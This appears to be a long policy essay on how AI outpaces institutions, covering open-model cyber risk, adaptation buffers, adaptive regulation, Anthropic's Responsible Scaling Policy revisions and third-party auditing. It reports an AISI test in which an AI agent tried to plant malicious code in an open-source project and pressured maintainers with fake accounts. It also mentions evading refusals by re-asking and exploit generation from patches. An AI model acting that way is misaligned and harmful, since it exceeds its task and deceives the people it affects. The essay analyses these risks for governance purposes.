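Anthropic's six-week delay is worthwhile only if the gap between AI and the institutions around it does harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this gap as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI does. It notes that existing safeguards may leave enough margin even as the gap grows, and that a gap of constant size may have been unsafe all along. Other scholars think slow adoption protects people because it limits the damage an immature technology can do.

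### AI as normal technology

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from invention to social change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Organisations and habits adapt only in the last stage. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades. The talk is based on a 2025 essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant.

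On this view, AI affects the world only as fast as organisations adopt it. A model that could run a hospital pharmacy harms no patients until a hospital uses it to run one. Slow adoption also gives people a chance to find faults while few depend on the product. If England's scan-reading software had contained a serious flaw, staff at the first trusts to use it could have found the flaw before other trusts started using the software.

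Critics objected that people had taken up chatbots very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later guide, summarised in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that instant access to a tool does not make it part of how people work. The adoption figures support them so far, since many employees have tried AI but few companies have reorganised around it.

Misuse is harder to fit into the theory, because criminals can use AI without waiting for an organisation to approve it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which also ran in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, accepts that AI poses risks of misuse but warns against trying to stop its spread the way governments tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation,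 and was somewhat enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A review on the legal website Jotwell adds that the case for treating AI as a normal technology is not an argument against laws on the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The post *AI is not normal technology* disputes predictions about AI that are based on earlier technologies. It argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike those technologies, and that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

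### Fast attackers and slow defenders

Slow adoption protects a hospital from the mistakes of its own AI, but not from criminals who use AI against it. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico's health system to send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). The report does not link the incident to AI, but the incident shows how an attack can disrupt care at a hospital, whether or not the hospital uses AI itself.

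That same month, researchers using AI found two roughly decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026), in *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency at first knew of no attacks that exploited them. Five days later, it had learned of some and gave civilian federal agencies three days to repair their systems. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. He thinks this imbalance may be temporary, because AI could one day install repairs automatically without interrupting a website.

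Even a well-staffed software maker can leave attackers an opening. Because Firefox is open-source, anyone can read a repair to its code before the updated browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave such repairs to GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Just by visiting a malicious website, a user would let the attacker copy files from their computer.

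AI developers also adopt AI quickly, and they use it to build the next models. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities can grow faster even if no bank or hospital adopts AI. Bottlenecks in research limit this effect, but slow adoption in the rest of the economy does not give the people who test new models more time.

The strongest evidence for calm is that the worst predictions about hacking have not come true. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls that one commentator expected "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos Preview. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 has reached the same class of ability, yet more than a month after its release he saw little sign of major change. He concluded that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. After the wave of incidents that people in the field call Black October, Lambert, who says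 he is no security expert, doubts that "fine" is the right word and expects companies to be forced into expensive changes in how they work with software. He still thinks open models accelerate existing trouble rather than create a new kind.

As Lambert points out, finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, so criminals also need time to make use of a new model. A couple of months is too short to show how much damage they can do once they have had that time.

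### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests treating the period before a dangerous capability spreads as time to prepare. She calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins once people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model fully has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. When OpenAI described its models as only on the verge of helping novices make known pathogens, Toner thought the buffer for that capability had already begun.

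The buffer exists because training the best model of the day becomes ever more expensive, while matching a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper. A government that wants to know how close AI is to outperforming people can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But if it fears that a novice will use AI to attack the power grid, it has to worry about everyone who can run a model capable enough to help, and their number keeps growing. Toner therefore thinks permanent restrictions would become more invasive and less effective. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, as well as limiting the spread.

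It is hard to say exactly when a forecast becomes clear, but the part of the buffer after the capability appears is easier to estimate. It is roughly the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. However, Kimi's weights had been public since 4 November, so the 93 days include a month in which anyone could already download the model. For abilities at Kimi's level, this part of the buffer therefore lasted 64 days, or about two months.

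*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives a longer average lag for general ability in the first months of the year. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the gap in task length is 4.4 months and that open models double their time horizon every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the newest estimate for the best models is a doubling every 3.6 months, so open models may not be catching up.

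Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. Lee and Barry (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in an Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British testing institute AISI, had given a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no staff trying to stop it.

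The estimates do not show whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. The American testing centre CAISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking, where it matched a closed model from February 2026, than overall, where it matched one from December 2025. Public tests may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

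Open-weight models also vary in how available they are. Large ones need expensive hardware, but criminals can rent it, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites a 2025 finding that models able to run on a home computer catch up with the best models within a year. AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 each with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

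### Which defences could be ready in time

A defence that only needs distributing has a fair chance of being ready within three to seven months. Companies with their own security staff can repair many known flaws in that time, but volunteer projects had a large backlog even when few people had access to Mythos. Governments can also write plans for recovering from a major cyberattack and buy protective equipment for a pandemic, both of which Toner recommends.

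Toner's more ambitious suggestions take much longer. She wants operators of critical infrastructure to rework their security practices, but English hospitals needed far more than seven months just to install government-funded software. Checks on who orders synthetic DNA may need a new law, and California took a year to pass and bring into force a narrow AI law that had already failed once. A universal flu vaccine needs years of research. Toner offers her list only as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field, but the differences in timing do not depend on its details.

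Slow defences therefore have to start before the dangerous capability appears. Toner proposes gaining time through better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do and limited measures to delay their wide release. Giving defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, also gains time. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also does not expect the approach to work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

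### When competition closes the gap

The lag inside organisations could also end without anyone learning to oversee AI. Suppose that firms that have people check important decisions produce 90% of an industry's output and grow by 10% a year, while firms that have dropped these checks produce the rest and grow by 30%. The firms without checks would produce 20% of the output after five years and 58% after 15. The industry would have adapted to AI because these firms grew faster, even if none of the others had dropped their checks.

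Competition can punish carelessness, as it did after Knight Capital's faulty trades. But Knight bore the losses from its own mistake. If the damage falls on others or takes years to appear, the careless firm keeps its advantage. Lake describes an incident that shows how a human check can prevent harm. During a security test at AISI in July, an AI agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused, but a project that merged changes automatically might have let the code in.

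Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. They argue that as AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power in each one, and those who gain wealth from AI can use that wealth to shape laws and culture. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, because each step may look like a sensible way to save money.

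Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility seriously but reply that delegation alone does not prove it. People may keep the right to decide, the means to replace an AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains, which investigators can check. A hospital that lets AI read every scan can reverse its decision while it still employs radiologists who can do the work, but perhaps not 20 years later, when they have retired and nobody has trained successors. Slow adoption helps by keeping those skills in use, though competition puts pressure on the hospitals that pay for them.

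### Slow decisions and legitimacy

Safety aside, deliberation is worth the time because people are more willing to accept a rule if those affected had a say in it. Nick McIntosh, in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, makes this case for universities, where he says AI changes in weeks, committees work in semesters, and staff decide every day whether to use the latest tool. McIntosh, who works at RMIT University Vietnam and holds a fellowship from Google, thinks nobody can synchronise these timescales. Faster committees would lose the deliberation that makes their decisions legitimate, and a ban on unofficial tools would hide what staff need.

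He cites a survey of nearly 2,000 American university staff in which 94% used AI tools for work, but 46% knew of no policy on them and 56% used tools that their university had not provided or approved. These figures weaken his defence of slow committees. In his example, a working group spends 14 months on an assessment policy. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about elevenfold in that time. Meanwhile, people settle the matter through thousands of individual choices made without deliberation.

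McIntosh proposes giving committees better information without changing how fast they work. A named person or small team would follow AI developments and staff practice, and the committee would have to consider their advice but could reject it. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, such a team could have identified which courses relied on it. The proposal would help a university notice changes sooner, but it would not speed up the university's response.

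### Where delay protects and where it harms

Delay tends to protect people when nothing dangerous can happen until the slow organisation acts, and to harm them when somebody else can act in the meantime.

| Slow step | What happens meanwhile | Effect of delay |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital tries out a new diagnostic tool | Patients receive the same care as before | Protects, unless the tool has already proved its worth |
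| A company keeps human checks on its AI | Its mistakes spread more slowly | Protects outsiders, but may cost the company business |
| A university debates its policy on AI | Staff use tools that nobody has assessed | Makes the policy more legitimate but leaves current use unsupervised |
| A power company improves its computer security | Attackers obtain better models | Harms |
| A government prepares checks on DNA orders | Models that could help a novice spread | Harms |
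| A regulator learns to oversee automated AI research | Developers build the next models | Harms |

Some protective delays become dangerous as AI improves. A hospital that tests each security update for two weeks protects its patients from updates that could disable vital equipment. The delay adds little risk if attackers need months to exploit the flaw that the update fixes. If AI can produce an attack before the update arrives, the delay becomes dangerous, and the hospital has to test faster or disconnect the machines it has not yet updated.

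## Rules designed to be revised

When a hospital's two-week test of security updates becomes too slow, someone has to notice and change the rule. In adaptive regulation, rule-makers try to settle such questions in advance by writing into a rule when it will change, on what evidence and by whose decision. For example, the hospital could decide now to cut its test to two days if attacks start to appear within a week of each update.

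Rules designed to be revised have many supporters, but there is little general evidence that they work. *Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, recommends continuous monitoring of AI and rules that adjust when measured effects pass a set level. It says that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays but gives no figures, and Banifatemi works for Cognizant, which sells monitoring tools. There is more evidence for particular designs, several of which are older than modern AI.

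### Reviews and expiry dates

A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law by a certain date, while an expiry clause ends the law on that date unless legislators renew it. Canada has long used expiry dates for its banking law. The Bank Act bars banks from doing business after a set date, so Parliament has to revisit the law before then. These dates used to come every ten years, and since 1992 they have come about every five. Parliament can also simply postpone the date, as it did when it moved the 2017 date to 2019.

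The main objection to expiry dates is that renewing rules becomes a habit. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 new surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing one of the other two while the public did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An expiry date forces a vote, but the vote is worth little if people cannot find out how the rule has worked.

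The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to extend the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

If reviews take place every R months and each change takes T months to come into force, the evidence behind a rule is between T and T + R months old. When reviews take place every four years and changes take 18 months, the evidence is up to 66 months old. Yearly reviews would reduce this maximum to 30 months, and monthly reviews to 19. Beyond a certain point, more frequent reviews make little difference unless officials can also act faster on the findings.

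### Changing a threshold without a new law

Legislators can shorten T by fixing the purpose of a rule and letting officials update the technical details. The AI Act does this for its systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission can change by a delegated act. The Commission consults experts, then sends the new threshold to the European Parliament and national governments. It becomes law unless either objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use one to abolish the developers' duties.

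The Commission still has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Suppose that the leading developers use three times as much computing each year, while better methods cut the computing needed for any given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 operations to train with about 1.1 × 10^24, so a regulator concerned about that level of ability should lower the threshold to that figure. But the largest models would also use nine times as much computing as before, so a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold to 9 × 10^25. The Act's wording supports either change, since it lists improved algorithms as a reason to amend the threshold and also calls for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

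The Commission can avoid part of this problem by designating individual models below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can then consider test results and the number of users as well as computing. California's arrangement is weaker because only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53, including its threshold of 10^26 operations. From 2027, a state department has to recommend each year whether to update them.

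The best evidence for delegated updates comes from the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member six months later without another ratification. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals, by 1998. In 1990 members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Manufacturers had found substitutes, and scientists could measure both the chemicals and the ozone, whereas AI regulators have nothing as reliable to measure.

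Critics object that unelected officials can use such powers to make a law much stricter or more lenient with little public attention. A company that wants a higher threshold can concentrate its lobbying on one small office.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision. The regulator sees how the product behaves before writing permanent rules for it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016. Firms apply, agree on safeguards for their customers, and usually test for about six months, sometimes with a restricted licence or a waiver of particular rules. The authority accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, and 41 of these ran tests.

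In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, the economists Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues measured the sandbox's effects, using the fact that firms entered in successive groups. Entering increased the capital that firms raised by 15% and their chance of raising any by 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and took out more patents. The study suggests that investors found it easier to judge firms that the regulator had examined.

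These are benefits to the firms. The study did not measure whether customers were better off or whether the authority wrote better rules sooner, which matters more for closing the lag. Investors may treat admission as an endorsement, although the regulator has approved only a test.

The AI Act requires every EU country to provide at least one sandbox for AI. A sandbox could work well for a tool that ranks job applicants, because a regulator can limit the trial to a few employers. It suits the most capable general-purpose models less well, because even in a small trial, one customer might be able to use the model to attack thousands of computers.

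### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A manufacturer of medical software in the United States normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that learns from new data would need these reviews repeatedly. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original product. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will test each one and what result it must reach, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review.

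In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, with such a plan in place. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the practice into law in December 2022. Under such a plan, a supplier of software that reads chest scans could retrain it on images from older machines, provided the new version found at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test scans.

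So far the evidence mainly shows that manufacturers and the FDA can make the procedure work, not that patients receive better software sooner. The manufacturer also does the testing, and errors can accumulate. If each of ten updates has a 5% chance of making the software worse in a way the tests miss, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

A plan also covers only the changes the developer foresaw. That is reasonable for software that reads scans, because its task stays the same from one version to the next. But the developer of a general-purpose model often finds out what a new version can do only after training it, and so could hardly list the changes beforehand.

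### If-then commitments at AI developers

AI developers have dealt with this by planning for capabilities instead of changes. They make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution once a model shows a stated capability. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first developer to base a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on such promises. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft, and would pause if it could not do so in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

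The promises changed what the company did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits them with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into live products, keep them cheap, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. The people involved had different managers and other priorities, and a written requirement got them to work together. Karnofsky helped to devise this kind of policy and later led its revision at Anthropic, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

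The conditions were harder to judge than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it also had no strong evidence that it was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

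The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records eight revisions in less than three years. The table lists the most important changes, with the best case for seeing each as learning or as a weakening of the policy.

| Version | Change | Case for learning | Case for weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed list of tests | Frequent deadlines left no time to improve the tests | Outsiders no longer know which result triggers a precaution |
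| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | The promise was about to fall due |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to this risk | The standard first applied about a week later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public goals and risk reports replace the promise to pause | One company cannot make AI safe by pausing alone | The promise disappeared as models neared the thresholds |
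| 3.2, April 2026 | A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand outside review | Adds a check on management | Anthropic still proposes the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI's help with research counts only if progress as a whole speeds up | Matches the danger that the threshold was meant to catch | Makes the threshold harder to cross |

Anthropic described most of the changes in versions 3.1 and 3.3 as clarifications or refinements, though 3.3 also revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

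The change in version 2.1 drew a complaint that Anthropic could retract a commitment without public scrutiny. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports a spokesperson's reply that the company has a defined process for changing the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. This process prevents hasty changes, but everyone in it works for or oversees the company that the rule burdens.

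Version 3.0 was the largest revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company now promises to take only some measures regardless of what its rivals do, and these mainly maintain its existing protections. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a company's models. It still promises to delay very capable models until it can make a strong case for their safety, but only if it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can make such a case themselves.

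Karnofsky sees this as fixing a design flaw. He thinks the old policy would have required the company to protect against state-backed thieves within about two years, which he believes it could do only by pausing, perhaps for years. He expects a lone pause would not persuade other developers to stop and would mostly look like a false alarm. The old rule also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold.

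Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that a company has to answer for promises it was always going to break, even if breaking them is right. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR took the change as a sign that Anthropic believes it has to put its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk are not keeping up with capabilities.

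Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but came to approve of it on balance. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The old policy started from strict measures and allowed exceptions, whereas the new one starts from weaker measures and adds to them under certain conditions. However, they fear that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing more in return.

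Learning is the more convincing explanation when a company changes a rule because of something it discovered, as Anthropic did with its three-monthly tests. Both explanations apply to Version 3.0, which was partly a response to discoveries about testing and partly to the burden of complying while competitors carried on. The new policy is more honest and gives the public more information, but it constrains the company less.

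### The threshold that Anthropic crossed in November

The revised policy soon faced a test. Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated AI research if, among other conditions, it sees AI double the rate of progress, or expects it to, so that two years' progress takes one. If models normally become nine times better in a year, by some measure, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better (9 × 9) in the same time.

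Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. No one can measure acceleration precisely enough to apply a rule that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2. Outside review had already shown how much judgement is involved. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

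On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think that its newest model had crossed the threshold by itself. Taking expected models into account lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which is useful when test results lag behind the research. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

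Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It must also submit a risk report to outside review if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic says that the company has crossed the threshold but its newest model has not, so it is unclear whether this duty already applies.

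Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But Anthropic can also resume releases whenever it likes without breaking a promise. On 2 December, it still listed the July version of the policy as current.

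Public goals also seem to have some influence on what companies do. In October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to match or beat the combined results of all the outside testers in the company's reward programme. Anthropic set this goal and also judged whether it had met it.

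### Licensed private checkers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the state set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private firms to check whether AI developers achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete to offer better and cheaper checks. The state would supervise the firms and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Testing methods could then change as fast as AI while the law stayed the same. In June 2026, Amodei named this as one of two ways to organise compulsory testing, along with a government agency.

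American states have enacted parts of the design. Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028. Its law requires auditors to be independent and experienced, and gives them access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made audits compulsory there. In September 2026 the state passed SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The state has until January 2028 to certify them. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a special commission to choose these organisations (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 813*), but the signed law gives the work to an existing agency. According to CIO Dive, the governor also signed a bill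 for a state register of AI auditors.

Virginia's legislators considered a licensing scheme, described in LegiList's *SB 384*, but passed only an order to study one. The vote was 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to none in the other. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed this as a first step. It also reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would license competing verifiers and hold them to a single public standard on catastrophic risk. Congress has not passed it. Hadfield and Clark's design requires both compulsory checks, as in Illinois, and certified checkers, as in California, but no state has yet combined the two.

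The obvious danger is that developers will choose lenient checkers. Suppose that a checker would lose income F if it failed a client's model, because the client would go elsewhere. If it passes a dangerous model, the government discovers this with probability d and withdraws a licence worth L. Honesty pays only if

d·L > F

If the client is worth $5 million and the licence $50 million, the government has to catch more than one in ten false passes. There are so few frontier developers that each client would provide a large part of a checker's income, so F would be high compared with L. The temptation grows if a certificate also protects the developer in court, as the first draft of SB 813 proposed in 2025.

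This danger has already arisen in other industries. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and that drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Hadfield and Clark count on competition to improve checks, but it made these garages more lenient.

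In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

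A state could assign and pay AI checkers in the same way. Repeating their work would be harder than measuring smoke again, because few people can test frontier models and the tests are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided for free. One of the models METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. A checker that cannot afford its tools has to rely on the company it is checking, although this does not mean that METR was lenient.

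### What these designs depend on

All these designs depend on measurement. The Montreal Protocol's members could tighten its limits quickly because they trusted the ozone figures, while Anthropic spent much of 2026 redefining what its research threshold measured. The designs also need someone with the authority to act on what is measured. The Commission can change its computing threshold unless Parliament or governments object, but California's technology department can only advise.

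Whoever has that authority must also be able to resist the industry. Gujarat achieved this fairly cheaply by changing who chose and paid the auditors. A developer's own framework offers the least protection, because the same company writes the rule, measures the capability and decides what to do. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), Mowshowitz predicted that developers would change or ignore any threshold that a model crossed without apparent harm, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. If he is right, their precautions depend more on managers' judgement than on the written threshold.

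Measurements of AI will often be unclear, so it matters what happens if nobody can agree. Canada's Bank Act sets a date after which banks have to stop doing business unless Parliament acts, which gives both sides a strong reason to settle. The EU's computing threshold stays at its old value until the Commission changes it. Under its old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop development if safeguards were not ready, but under the new one development normally continues.

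## Using AI to do the work of governance

Rules that adapt to AI still need officials who can read the evidence, consult the people affected and draft the changes in time. Perhaps AI can help them do this work faster. But if AI research tools also halve the time AI capability takes to double, officials will have to respond twice as fast just to avoid falling further behind.

### Which tasks AI already does

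AI is well established for reading what companies submit to regulators. In mid-2025 the FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa to summarise side-effect reports, compare drug labels and suggest sites for inspection. The FDA says more than 70% of its staff had used it by December. The May 2026 version can search more than 40 formerly separate systems at once, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). A reviewer of a new implant can ask one question instead of searching separately for earlier applications, trial results and safety reports. The law firm Fox Rothschild cites the agency's statement that tasks which once took two to three days now take six minutes. The saving is much smaller if a reviewer then needs a day to check the answer.

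Regulators are at an earlier stage in using AI to check whether companies follow the rules. In December 2025, the FDA gave its staff AI agents to help with inspections, compliance and other work. AI also does much of the testing of AI models.

Drafting rules is more contested. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. One employee recalled that at a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but lacked the text of the regulation itself. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury tool that finds regulations to abolish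 and drafts the documents for doing so. Faster drafting can therefore also speed up the removal of safeguards.

Agencies also use AI to handle comments and requests from the public. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to classify each comment on a proposed rule as for, against or neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). In November, the US health department was testing AI on freedom-of-information requests, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

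### Why the US government adopts AI slowly

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US federal government is adopting AI too slowly to oversee the companies that build it. Agencies have few technical specialists, outdated computer systems and many records that are not digital. Buying software is slow, and legal requirements are heavy. An official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gains little if it works. Companies, by contrast, have to adopt useful tools or lose business, and what they learn from one tool helps them use the next.

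Vaintrob fears two outcomes. The government may never catch up and may become too weak to act, leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. Or it may adopt AI slowly until a crisis, such as a foreign attack on its computers, and then rush to install powerful systems with little testing and few staff who understand them.

She wants to make careful adoption easier. Agencies could accept each other's security approvals, pay specialists more, organise their data and focus on a few safeguards that staff could maintain even in an emergency. She would prioritise the agencies that matter most for AI, such as the national standards institute and the bureau that enforces export controls. In case adoption stays slow anyway, she proposes independent auditors who could stand in for the government, and teams of experts ready to join it at short notice.

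Readers who replied to her online raised several objections. A government that depends on AI may be less willing to restrict it, and its purchases give AI companies more money to build stronger models. One critic saw no evidence for her claim that gradual adoption is safer than a later rush. Another doubted that outside teams would help in a crisis, because agencies would still have to approve the teams' tools and train staff to use them. Critics also said that a lack of will holds back AI regulation more than a lack of skill does. They cited California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed even though, in their view, it was competently written.

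Vaintrob answered that the government is a small customer compared with the private sector, and that companies would find it even easier to influence officials who had no expertise of their own. She thinks good regulation takes both will and skill. The critics are probably right about passing laws, but an agency that has to examine dozens of models under an existing law also needs skill.

A year later, agencies were using much more AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses that 41 agencies reported for 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Clearer instructions on what to report explain some of the increase. The Defense Department does not have to report its uses. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total. Of the projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage.

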